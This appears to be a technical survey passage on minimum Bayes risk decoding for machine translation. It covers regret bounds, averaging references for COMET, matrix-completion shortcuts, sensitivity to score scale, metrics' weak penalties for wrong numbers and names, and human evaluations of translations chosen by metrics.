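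$$\text{Regret} \le 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{|D|}} + 2d\,\alpha_{\text{err}}$$

More samples and more training data shrink every term except the last. The exact size of that term is doubtful. The factor *d* appears in the theorem's statement but not at the end of the proof, and with 1,024 dimensions it makes the term 1,024 times larger. The definition of $\alpha_{\text{err}}$ also compares the embeddings of two different outputs, so it would not be zero even for a perfect metric. The proof instead compares the correct and incorrect embeddings of the same output, which is presumably the intended definition.

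The main point holds without embeddings, so it also applies to COMET and MetricX. If *u'* is within $\varepsilon$ of the true utility for every candidate and reference, each candidate's expected utility is also off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the chosen candidate is at most 2$\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. With an error of up to 0.05, a candidate with a true utility of 0.80 could score 0.75 while one with a true utility of 0.71 scores 0.76, and MBR would pick the worse one. More pseudo-references would not help, because the error comes from the metric, not the averaging.

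This is a separate problem from non-linearity. An inner product of sentence embeddings satisfies Assumption 1 but may still give a high score to a translation that states the wrong time, while a highly non-linear metric could be an excellent measure of quality. The theorem does not determine which of them has the smaller $\varepsilon$, and for real metrics only comparisons with human judgements can show that.

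### Stated limitations and later theory

In their limitations section, Ichihara and colleagues again acknowledge that COMET and MetricX are not linear. They add that their analysis covers only random and temperature sampling, ignores the way language models build text token by token, and includes no experiments on real language tasks. They also have not proved that their bounds are tight, which would require a lower bound on MBR's regret that they leave to future work. Yet they write that the bound in one simulation is clearly "tight when compared to the actual regret observed".

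Later work has tended to cite the result without its caveats. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) lists theoretical guarantees among the advantages of MBR and contrasts them with beam search, which "lacks non-vacuous theoretical guarantees regarding output quality". Theorem 1 is also vacuous with 128 samples and 1,024-dimensional embeddings. The narrower claim about sampling error, which does not depend on embeddings, is defensible.

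*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) trains a model to produce outputs that MBR would select, so that it needs only one generation at run time. The paper assumes that the utility lies between 0 and 1 but does not require it to be an inner product. According to the abstract, the expected training update points in a direction consistent with MBR's objective in an idealised setting, but this result does not bound regret. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) proposes a new decomposition of MBR, which grew out of discussions about how to normalise utility functions.

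## Averaging the references before scoring them with COMET

With 1,024 samples, MBR decoding needs more than a million scores for each sentence it translates. Averaging the pseudo-references into a single aggregate reference and scoring each candidate once against it reduces this to 1,024. If the utility is linear, this shortcut picks the same candidate as full MBR. COMET is not linear, so the shortcut can pick a worse candidate, and drawing more samples does not correct the error. But the losses in translation experiments were small.

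### The shortcut step by step

Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, applied the shortcut to COMET as follows.

1. Draw *n* samples from the model, to serve as both candidates and pseudo-references.
2. Run COMET's encoder once on the source and once on each sample, which gives one vector per text.
3. Average the reference vectors entry by entry:

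$$\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

4. Run COMET's small scoring network once per candidate, with $\bar r$ in place of a reference vector, and output the candidate with the highest score.

Full MBR skips step 3 and runs the scoring network on every pair in step 4. Both methods run the encoder once per text, as Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) had already recommended in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Averaging the references reduces only the number of scoring runs, from 1,048,576 to 1,024.

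The idea is older than neural metrics. DeNero, Chiang and Knight (2009), in *Fast Consensus Decoding over Translation Forests*, averaged the word-sequence counts that BLEU uses. On lists of 1,000 translations, their procedure improved BLEU about as much as MBR did and was 80 times faster on average.

### Why averaging is exact for a linear utility

DeNero and colleagues give a short derivation. Suppose the utility is a weighted sum of features of the reference, $f_j(r)$, with weights $w_j(h)$ that depend only on the candidate. The weights are then constant when we average over references, so they can be taken outside the average:

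$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[u(h, r)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\sum_j w_j(h)\, f_j(r)\Big] = \sum_j w_j(h)\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_j(r)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the score of *h* against the averaged features.

One of their examples is word precision, the share of a candidate's words that also occur in the reference. In the train example, "the", "9:15" and "train" occur in all three samples, "was" occurs in two, and every other word occurs in one. Against these averages, candidate A ("The 9:15 train was cancelled") scores

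$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}}{5} = 0.8$$

Scoring A against each sample separately gives 1, 0.6 and 0.8, and the mean is again 0.8. Both methods also give 0.62 for B and 0.72 for C. The averaging is exact, but the metric is still poor because it ranks the mistranslation C above the correct translation B.

For non-linear measures such as BLEU, DeNero and colleagues present the procedure as a new objective rather than a form of MBR. They also warn that the measure is often undefined for the average. For example, the average may contain a word 0.7 times, which no real sentence can. Two formulas that agree on every real sentence can disagree on such fractions. COMET has a similar problem, since an averaged embedding may not correspond to any sentence, and COMET was trained only with real references.

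### How averaging can reverse a choice

For each candidate, the error of the shortcut is the gap between the mean of a function and the function of the mean:

$$G(h) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[u(h, r)\big] - u(h, \bar r)$$

A one-dimensional example shows how large this gap can be. Each text is a single number, and half the references are at −1 and half at +1, so the averaged reference is 0. The utility is $u(h, r) = e^{-(h-r)^2}$, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 with distance.

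| Candidate | Against −1 | Against +1 | True expected utility | Against the averaged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | **0.51** | 0.37 |
| *h* = 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | **1.00** |

Full MBR picks *h* = 1, but the shortcut picks *h* = 0 and loses 0.14 in expected utility. Unlike the sampling error from the previous section, this error does not shrink as *n* grows. With a million references, half at each end, the average is still 0.

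Something similar could happen with an ambiguous sentence. The German "Wir treffen uns an der Bank" means either "We'll meet at the bank" or "We'll meet at the bench". If half the samples say "bank" and half say "bench", the averaged vector lies between the two meanings, and the closest candidate might be a vague one such as "We'll meet there". *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* describes MBR as choosing the candidate at the centre of the samples, treating high utility between two texts as a short distance. Averaging replaces that centre with the mean of the vectors, which may be far from every sample.

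Whether the shortcut chooses the right candidate depends on how far apart the references are. With references at −0.5 and +0.5, the candidate at 0 has a true expected utility of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a candidate at 0.5. The shortcut still overestimates the middle candidate, giving it a score of 1, but chooses correctly. It chooses the wrong candidate only when the references are further out than about ±0.78.

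Expanding the exponential as a power series shows that the utility in this example is an inner product of two infinitely long lists of numbers, one computed from *h* and the other from *r*. Averaging the references' lists would give the correct answer. The shortcut can therefore fail even when a utility satisfies the convergence theorem's inner-product assumption, because the shortcut requires the utility to be linear in the vector that one averages.

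Let $h^*$ be full MBR's choice and $\hat h$ the shortcut's. Since $\hat h$ scores at least as high as $h^*$ against the averaged reference, the utility lost is at most $G(h^*) - G(\hat h)$. However large the gap is, the shortcut can therefore lose utility only if the gap differs between candidates.

### What averaging does inside COMET

Three of the features that COMET passes to its scoring network involve the reference: *r* itself, the product $h \odot r$ and the absolute difference $|h - r|$. The first two are linear in *r*, so computing them from the averaged reference gives their exact means. The absolute difference is not linear, so averaging the references first can change it. Suppose one entry of the candidate's vector is 0, and the same entry is −1 in half the references and +1 in the other half. The average absolute difference is 1, but the absolute difference from the averaged reference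 is 0, so the candidate appears to match perfectly in that entry.

If all the references lie on the same side of the candidate in a given entry, averaging is exact there too. Averaging causes an error only where the candidate lies among the references, and there it always underestimates the difference. If the network gives higher scores for smaller differences, as one would expect, averaging favours candidates in the middle of the references.

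The feed-forward network is also non-linear. For a smooth function of one variable, the gap between the average of the scores and the score against the averaged reference is approximately half the curvature times the variance of the references, so doubling their spread roughly quadruples the gap. This suggests that averaging should work well when the samples are close paraphrases and badly when they differ in meaning.

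### How much quality the shortcut cost

Vamvas and Sennrich tested the shortcut on newstest22, the 2022 WMT test set, translating between English and German and between English and Russian. They drew samples with epsilon sampling, used COMET-22 as the utility, and graded the outputs with BLEURT-20 because it is unrelated to the metrics they used for selection. The table gives averages over the four translation directions, with times in seconds per segment. The two-stage method uses the averaged reference to cut the list to 20 candidates, then runs full MBR on those 20 with all the pseudo-references.

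| Method | Samples | BLEURT-20 | Scoring time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | – | 73.17 | – | 0.2 |
| Full MBR | 1,024 | 74.93 | 23.1 | 27.9 |
| Averaged reference | 1,024 | 74.67 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Two-stage | 1,024 | 74.87 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Full MBR | 256 | 74.76 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Averaged reference | 256 | 74.56 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Two-stage | 256 | 74.70 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

With 1,024 samples, averaging the references cut scoring time by 95% and kept about 85% of full MBR's gain over beam search. The two-stage method kept about 97% of that gain. The loss from averaging was largest for English to German (0.43 points) and not statistically significant for Russian to English (0.06). On COMET-22 itself, full MBR scored 87.1, averaging 86.8 and beam search 84.3.

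But averaging looks less useful when compared with full MBR on 256 samples, which scored higher than averaging with 1,024 and took half the total time. Once scoring is fast, most of the time goes into generating the samples, and averaging doesn't shorten that step. Someone with a fixed amount of time would have done better to draw fewer samples and use the two-stage method.

With chrF as the utility, averaging the references barely changed the result, from 73.44 to 73.41. chrF is not linear either, but it is close to linear. If a character sequence occurs at most once in any text, averaging its matches with each reference gives exactly the same number as matching it against its average count in the references. chrF is non-linear because sequences can repeat, because it divides by the reference's length, and because of the formula it uses to combine precision and recall. Samples for one sentence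 tend to have similar lengths, so the division has little effect.

The small COMET losses have several likely causes. The samples were probably quite similar, since on average only 671 to 750 of the 1,024 were distinct, depending on the translation direction. Part of the gap introduced by averaging the references is also the same for all candidates, so that part doesn't affect their ranking. Finally, a list of several hundred translations usually has many near the top with almost equal expected utility, so choosing the wrong one lowers the expected utility only slightly.

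Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024) found that averaging caused two to three times the loss that Vamvas and Sennrich found. Their paper, *MBRS*, presents a software library for MBR and compares several fast methods on samples from M2M100, a multilingual translation model. Averaging lowered the COMET score from 83.9 to 83.0 for English to German and from 83.0 to 82.3 for German to English. The loss may have been larger because M2M100's samples were more varied, but the paper's results do not isolate the cause. Averaging cut the scoring step from 277.5 milliseconds to 0.3, but the whole selection process only from 618 to 326, because encoding took most of the remaining time.

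The loss would probably be even larger for ambiguous sentences, for candidates pooled from very different systems, and for open-ended instructions, which can have different kinds of answers.

### Averaging in groups

A compromise is to use several averages instead of one. Vamvas and Sennrich split the references at random into equal groups, averaged each group, and scored every candidate against each average, a method they call partial aggregation. On an earlier test set, they counted how often the candidate chosen by full MBR was among the method's top 20. By this measure, partial aggregation with COMET-22 did better than using the same number of individual references, but only up to 16 groups.

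The advantage may end because averaging references in groups barely reduces the gap. A random group of 64 references is spread out almost as widely as the full set, so averaging it causes almost the same error. If the utility is quadratic in the reference, using groups of size *g* leaves about $1 - 1/g$ of the original gap, which is 98% for 1,024 references in 16 groups. Scoring against individual references gives a noisy estimate but has no such gap, so it catches up as the number of references grows.

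It makes more sense to group similar references. *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) does this with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. With 64 centres and a single round of k-means, each candidate needs 64 scores instead of 1,024. The references within a cluster are close together, so averaging them does less damage. In the "Bank" example, one centre could represent "bank" and another "bench".

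Across six translation directions with M2M100, the average COMET score was 82.1, compared with 82.2 for full MBR. Scoring, including clustering, was 5.7 times faster, and the whole process was 1.8 times faster.

Deguchi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes COMET's scorer, a non-linear network, is roughly linear. To check whether averaging was reasonable, they measured how well distances between COMET's sentence vectors matched human ratings of similarity in meaning. The correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.32 for the language model COMET is built on. This is good evidence that clusters contain sentences with similar meanings, but it does not test the scorer's linearity. A more direct test is their experiment on 900 candidates pooled from nine translation models, in which a single centre scored 0.5 COMET points below full MBR.

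With 64 centres, the approximation in the same experiment scored higher than full MBR, at 87.0 against 86.7, because Deguchi and colleagues gave every cluster equal weight regardless of its size. This changes the distribution over references, so the result would not match full MBR even for a linear utility. When they weighted the clusters by size, which approximates full MBR more closely, the score fell to 86.6. They suggest that equal weights helped because beam search had filled the pool with near-duplicates. But equal weights may not have improved the translations. COMET-22 was both the utility and the evaluation metric, and with equal weights BLEU fell from 22.4 to 21.3 and BLEURT from 67.2 to 66.9.

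### Metrics that read the candidate and reference together

Averaging the references requires a vector for each reference that does not depend on the candidate. BLEURT and MetricX have no such vector, and one cannot average the texts themselves. *MBRS* lists the metrics that cannot use averaged references, including xCOMET and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference. DeNero and colleagues had already excluded TER and METEOR in 2009 because both align the candidate with a specific reference.

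A shortcut would also save the most computation for these metrics, because every pair requires a run of the full network. Researchers have instead reduced the number of pairs they score. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues, 2024) scores a random subset of the pairwise score matrix and estimates the rest. Its algorithm assigns a short vector to each candidate and each pseudo-reference, and adjusts these vectors until their inner products match the known scores. The inner products then fill in the missing entries. This in effect fits a small inner-product utility to the metric, separately for each sentence.

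This works only if a few numbers per text are enough to reproduce the matrix. As evidence, Trabelsi and colleagues report the singular values of the MetricX matrices, which measure how much each successive component contributes. For 128 samples, the first three averaged 93.4, 3.8 and 1.8, and they conclude that a single component captures most of the information. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a matrix in which every score was 0.73 would also have a first singular value of 93.4, with zeros after that, but would not show which candidate is best. The large first value may mostly reflect the average score, while the choice of candidate depends on the small differences that remain.

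The resulting translations are better evidence. Trabelsi and colleagues translated passages with a version of Google's PaLM language model and used an earlier version of MetricX, on which higher scores are better. For English to German, computing only one sixteenth of the 16,384 scores lowered the MetricX score from 77.01 to 76.50, while the COMET-22 score rose slightly, from 83.52 to 83.63. But running full MBR on 32 of the 128 samples takes the same number of scores, and it reached 76.43 on MetricX and 83.52 on COMET-22 without needing the other 96 samples.

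Professional translators saw a larger difference when Trabelsi and colleagues had them mark errors in 65 examples where the methods all disagreed, this time starting from 256 samples. The average error score was 1.17 for full MBR, 1.37 for matrix completion and 1.57 for MBR on a smaller set of samples, where lower is better. COMET-22 scores put the three methods in the opposite order. Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that the translators' ranking is uncertain with only 65 examples, but it is a reason not to treat equal COMET scores as proof of equal quality.

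In *Agreement-Constrained Probabilistic Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Natsumi, Deguchi and colleagues (2025) improved on matrix completion by guiding the estimates with a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. This reduced the approximation error by a factor of up to three and gave better translations with a comparable amount of computation. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) simplified the matrix in a similar way, but to correct the scores rather than to save computation.

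*PEAR* (2026) introduced a metric that takes the source and two translations together and predicts how much better one translation is than the other. Swapping the translations should only flip the sign of the score, so one can compute half of the matrix and copy the other half with its sign reversed. On lists of 100 candidates for English to German, this lowered the xCOMET score of the chosen translations only from 0.855 to 0.854. The number of scores to compute still grows with the square of the number of samples.

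The two-stage method could also help here, because its stages can use different metrics. Averaged COMET could cut 1,024 candidates to 20, and choosing among those with MetricX would then take about 20,000 scores instead of a million. The first-stage metric must be good enough to keep the best candidates. When Vamvas and Sennrich used chrF to cut the list and COMET-22 to choose from it, the result scored 74.4 on BLEURT-20, compared with 74.9 when they used COMET-22 for both.

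### The choice depends on the scale of the scores

The difference between the mean of a function and the function of the mean also affects full MBR, even though full MBR doesn't average the references. MBR averages scores, so its choice depends on how far apart the scores are, not only on their order.

Suppose one candidate scores 0.80 against every pseudo-reference, and another scores 0.95 against half of them and 0.60 against the other half. The averages are 0.80 and 0.775, so MBR picks the first. If every score is raised to the fourth power, the first candidate gets 0.41 every time, while the second gets 0.81 or 0.13, an average of 0.47. MBR then picks the second, although the transformation left the order of the individual scores unchanged.

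Adding a constant to all scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes MBR's choice, but almost any other change of scale can. Researchers, however, judge metrics largely by whether they rank translations correctly. The WMT24 tests that *PEAR* uses, for example, measure accuracy on pairs of translations of the same segment, with an adjustment for ties. Raising a metric's scores to the fourth power would leave its ranking of every such pair unchanged but could change MBR's choice, so two metrics with equally good rankings can lead to different outputs.

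Training on human ratings gives a metric a definite scale, but that scale is partly a convention. Suppose one candidate has a minor error according to every pseudo-reference, and another has a major error according to a quarter of them and no errors according to the rest. With MQM's weights of 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, their average error scores are 1 and 1.25, so MBR picks the first. If the protocol counted a major error as 3, the second would average 0.75 and MBR would pick it instead. A metric could predict either set of ratings perfectly, and ranking tests cannot determine which weight is right.

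The effect is probably small for most sentences, because raising scores to a power is almost linear over a narrow range. If the second candidate's scores were 0.85 and 0.73 instead of 0.95 and 0.60, the first would win on both scales. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* divided each utility by its column total and raised the result to different powers. With COMET, the quality of the chosen translations stayed relatively stable. The scale is more likely to matter when candidates match some pseudo-references well and others badly, as with an ambiguous source sentence. Averaging the references is also riskiest in these cases.

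## Errors in numbers and names that COMET let through

MBR chooses by average score, so its choice depends on how much each kind of error lowers the score. In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich found that wrong numbers and names lowered COMET's scores very little, and that MBR with COMET chose translations with more of these errors as a result. They tested versions of COMET from 2020 and 2021. Newer metrics penalise wrong numbers more heavily, at least in tests with one planted error, but the evidence on names is less reassuring.

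### Using MBR to find a metric's faults

If a metric overrates some kind of bad translation, the highest-scoring of 100 samples will often be of that kind. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich used this effect to look for faults in metrics. They trained a German-to-English model and an English-to-German model, and drew 100 plain samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction. The samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references. The utilities were BLEU, chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words), a 2020 COMET trained on direct assessments and a 2021 COMET trained on MQM ratings.

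An initial reading of the outputs showed errors in numbers and names. In one German sentence, a musician named Green leaves a band in 1970. MBR with chrF++ kept the year, but MBR with COMET chose a translation with 1980 instead. For another sentence, MBR with COMET chose a translation that misspelled the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

They then counted such mismatches automatically by comparing numbers with the source and people's names with a human translation. The table gives F1 scores, where higher is better. F1 combines the share of the output's numbers or names that are correct with the share of the expected ones that appear in the output.

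| Method | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

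Human translations score below 100 because the count treats some correct translations as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked the number mismatches by hand. False alarms made up about 3% of all numbers for each utility, while genuine errors made up 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 COMET. The evidence on names is weaker because they report no manual check of names, and the 2020 COMET did as well as BLEU for translation into English.

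The pseudo-references caused part of the 2021 version's poor result. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead selected the sample closest to two human translations, the 2021 version's number score rose from 82.4 to 91.4 into English and from 77.1 to 86.0 into German. The 2020 version's scores barely changed, so better references would not have fixed its problem with numbers.

### How much score a wrong number costs

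To measure the fault directly, Amrhein and Sennrich took a human translation as the candidate and made one small change to it, such as replacing a single digit or an entire number. They edited names and randomly chosen nouns in the same ways. The 100 pseudo-references stayed the same, so any change in the average score came from the edit.

The metric might fail to penalize a wrong digit only because the samples are so poor, so a repeat of the test used edited beam search outputs as candidates and two human translations as references. The table shows the average drop in the 2020 COMET model's score.

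| Edited word | Drop against samples | Drop against human translations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| Noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |

Good references roughly doubled the penalty for a wrong number, but a wrong noun still lowered the COMET score five times as much. The comparison is slightly unfair, because changing one letter of a noun usually produces a misspelling, whereas changing one digit produces another valid number. The gap remained with whole-word swaps, which avoid this problem. Against the samples, a different noun lowered the score by 0.32 into English and 0.35 into German, while a different number lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04.

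The average absolute difference between the COMET scores of two human translations of the same sentence was 0.111. An ordinary difference in wording could therefore easily change the score more than a wrong number would.

Changing a number lowered BLEU more than changing a noun did (1.69 points against 1.05), and it lowered chrF++ by about the same amount (1.32 against 1.41). Neither metric accounts for which words matter. But most samples repeat the correct number while their nouns vary, so a wrong number loses a match with nearly every pseudo-reference, whereas the original noun may not have matched many of them.

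### Why correlation with human ratings hides the fault

The organisers of the 2021 WMT metrics contest had already tested COMET on swapped numbers, and it mostly preferred the correct translation. The two results are compatible because, when two translations differ only in a number, even a tiny penalty for the error ranks the correct one higher. Real samples differ in several ways at once, so other differences can outweigh a small penalty.

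This example again uses the French sentence about the cancelled 9:15 train, and all the figures in this table are invented. "The 9:15 train was cancelled" would score 0.90 but is not among the samples. The metric subtracts 0.04 for a wrong time and 0.10 for a clumsy phrase.

| Candidate | Human rating | Average metric score |
|---|---|---|
| "The 9:50 train was cancelled." | 50 | **0.86** |
| "The train of 9:15 has been cancelled." | **90** | 0.80 |
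| "The 9:15 train was deleted." | 50 | 0.62 |
| "The train deletes at 9:15." | 20 | 0.35 |
| "Rain is likely tomorrow." | 0 | 0.05 |

MBR picks the first candidate, which would make a passenger miss the train if the 9:50 is running. Yet the correlation between the metric and the human ratings is 0.88, mainly because the metric gives the really bad translations low scores. MBR's choice depends on the order at the top, where the scores are so close that a slightly too small penalty can change the winner, so ranking the bottom three correctly doesn't help. Taking another 0.10 off the score of the candidate with the wrong time would correct the choice but raise the correlation only to 0.92.

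The fault can also go unnoticed if the rated translations contain few wrong numbers, because a metric that doesn't penalize them can still agree well with the ratings. Amrhein and Sennrich point out that beam search outputs contain fewer wrong numbers than the translations MBR selects.

### Linearity would not help

This fault is unrelated to COMET's non-linearity. Suppose a metric replaces every digit with the same symbol, turns each text into a vector and takes the inner product. This metric is linear, so the convergence theorem's assumption about the utility holds and averaging the references is exact. But it always gives "1970" and "1980" identical scores. BLEU and chrF++ are non-linear, yet they let through fewer wrong numbers than COMET did.

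In the theory of regret, blindness to numbers is an error in the utility itself, which more pseudo-references cannot reduce.

### Retraining COMET on planted errors

One possible remedy is to train COMET on more examples of wrong numbers and names. Amrhein and Sennrich took the translations between English and German in COMET's training data that contained a number or a name, and made copies with an error inserted in each. They gave each copy the original human rating minus a fixed penalty, and added about 61,000 copies to the 640,000 original examples. Then they retrained the 2020 COMET with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

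The smallest penalty made little difference. With the largest, the average drop in score from changing a number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, which was more than the drop from changing a noun (0.337). Replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a single letter of a noun.

The chosen translations improved much less than this tenfold increase would suggest. The F1 score for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 when translating into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German. For names, it rose from 65.3 to 66.5 into English and from 54.2 to 60.5 into German. The retrained COMET still did worse than both BLEU and chrF++ into German. Into English, it overtook chrF++ on numbers and BLEU on names, but beam search scored higher in all four cases. One likely reason for the small gains is that the retraining used the same kinds of edit as the sensitivity test, whereas real samples with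 wrong numbers also differ in other ways.

Planting more errors did not help either. The benefit peaked when errors made up about 10% of the data, then declined because the data contained fewer undamaged examples for contrast. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers very similarly, and that later training cannot easily undo this. However, the tenfold increase shows that the retrained metric could at least tell the numbers apart.

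The retraining also confirms that correlation is a poor measure of how heavily a metric penalizes particular errors. The penalty for a wrong number grew tenfold, but the average correlation with human ratings of whole systems across 18 language pairs changed by only 0.006.

### Training against errors in later metrics

*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) cites this work as a reason to add synthetic errors to the metric's training data. These errors were gross failures: random sentences, unrelated sentences on a similar topic, and phrases repeated up to ten times. The training data also included DEMETR, a collection of translations with many kinds of smaller planted errors.

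To test the result, they took Chinese-to-English and Hebrew-to-English translations in which xCOMET had found no errors, and introduced errors into them. The table shows how often xCOMET still found none, as a range over two model sizes and both language pairs.

| Planted error | Missed |
|---|---|
| Changed number | 0–3.2% |
| Changed name | 3.7–9.8% |
| Added text | 3.7–10.7% |

For the largest xCOMET model on Chinese, changing numbers and names typically lowered the score by around 20 points out of 100. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the earlier weakness "seems to now have been addressed successfully". The size of the drop supports this conclusion, since a 20-point penalty would outweigh most differences in style. But each test translation had only one error, and the old COMET also passed a test of that kind. The experiment also did not test xCOMET at choosing among samples.

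Google's developers concentrated on other failures. Juraska and colleagues found that MetricX-24, which they trained partly on synthetic errors, beat MetricX-23 on their own set of such errors. MetricX-25 uses the same kind of data. The description of MetricX-25 mentions failures such as added content and missing punctuation, but not wrong numbers or names, though it refers to the MetricX-24 paper for the full list.

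### Challenge sets in 2025 and 2026

A challenge set is a collection of test translations designed to expose particular weaknesses in metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* describes four, which cover added text, gender bias, low-quality and unusual outputs, and African languages. None of them targets numbers or names.

CoDrift, a test set for added text, contains 3,326 translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant content. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. CoDrift tests quality estimation, where the metric has no reference translation that would show the extra text does not belong.

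The metrics do much better on additions when they have a reference. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) kept the candidate fixed and introduced errors into the reference, which should normally lower the score. This resembles MBR, where the pseudo-references contain errors of their own. Appending a neighbouring passage to the reference, which adds related content that is not in the source, raised the score in only 3% of cases with the largest xCOMET and almost never with the largest MetricX-24. Reversing a negation raised it in 7% of cases with xCOMET and 4% with MetricX-24.

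Results were worse for names. When Kim and colleagues swapped names in references that contained few names, the score rose in 38% of cases with xCOMET and 30% with MetricX-24. These figures may be unreliable, because the planted errors seem to involve more than names. The same swaps raised chrF by 49 points on average, although a wrong name in the reference should reduce its overlap with a good translation. In the paper's German example, the original sentence contains no name, and the altered version rewords most of it.

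*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gives separate evidence that metrics penalise small substitutions too lightly. It uses 1,031 pairs of English translations that differ by one error, such as a missing subject or "king" in place of "duke". It also tests harmless changes, such as removing the space in a Chinese name. The table gives each metric's average drop in score on its own standardised scale, so drops can only be compared within a row.

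| Metric | Missing subject | Wrong title | Harmless change to a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.15 | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| xCOMET | 0.46 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

All three metrics penalised omissions clearly, but on COMET-22 and xCOMET a wrong title lowered the score hardly more than a missing space did. Quinjica and colleagues conclude that no metric reliably detects wrong titles. The negative values alone do not prove this, because standardising normally subtracts the average, so a value below zero may only mean a smaller drop than usual. For MBR, the relative size of the penalties matters more. A metric that penalises a wrong title barely more than a formatting change can easily score a fluent candidate with the wrong title above a clumsy one with the right title.

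*Omnilingual MT* reports a manual comparison in which automatic metrics mostly agreed with human judgements and detected obvious hallucinations and reversed meanings. But the metrics did not always weight a sentence's key words as a human reader would, and they tended to overrate literal translations.

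## Human ratings of translations chosen by learned metrics

Choosing translations with a metric that misses some errors can still give better results than beam search or greedy decoding, if the good choices outweigh the bad ones. Testing whether they do requires human ratings, because metrics can't settle the question. In two Google studies, raters marked errors in translations chosen this way, using the MQM protocol. In 2021, they found fewer errors in translations chosen with a learned metric than in beam search output. In 2024, with a much stronger translation model, raters generally found no improvement over greedy decoding when a single metric was used to choose, although the metric scores improved a great deal.

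### The 2021 evaluation

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, trained one model to translate English into German and another to translate German into English, each with about 375 million parameters. For each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction, they drew 1,000 plain samples and ran MBR with five utilities. Two were versions of the learned metric BLEURT, and the others were BLEU, chrF and YiSi, which compares word vectors from a pretrained language model and is not trained on ratings. Nine professional translators then marked the errors. The table gives average MQM totals per sentence, where lower is better.

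| Translation | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.388 | 0.447 |
| Beam search | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 1.661 | 0.272 |

Both versions of BLEURT beat beam search in both directions, but the difference was statistically significant only for translation into German. The human translation into English was rated poorly because it contained critical errors.

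MBR with BLEURT 0.2 reduced several kinds of major error in translations into German. Terms that did not suit the context fell from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58, awkward phrasing from 66 to 46, and omissions from 18 to 7. BLEU, which measures word overlap with the human reference, also fell, from 34.3 to 25.4. A drop in word overlap therefore does not by itself show that selection has made translations worse.

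### Warning signs in the same study

BLEURT scores were still too high for translations chosen by MBR with BLEURT as the utility function. With one human translation into German as the reference, BLEURT 0.2 gave these translations 79.0, a second human translation 75.6 and beam search output 71.6. It correctly ranked the human translation above beam search, but raters found four times as many errors in the MBR translations as in the second human translation.

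Freitag and colleagues listed three ways MBR might fail. The model's samples might not resemble human translations, the metric might be unreliable when the pseudo-references are poor, and a candidate might score well even against human references without being good. Automatic scores can reveal the first two problems, but only human ratings can reveal the third.

A test with a smaller model, of 93 million parameters, shows the third problem. Raters scored German translations from 0 to 6, with 6 the best. MBR with BLEURT 0.2 raised the larger model's rating from 4.47 to 4.67 but lowered the smaller model's from 4.31 to 3.55. The BLEURT score rose for both models, and the smaller model's went from 69.7 to 70.5.

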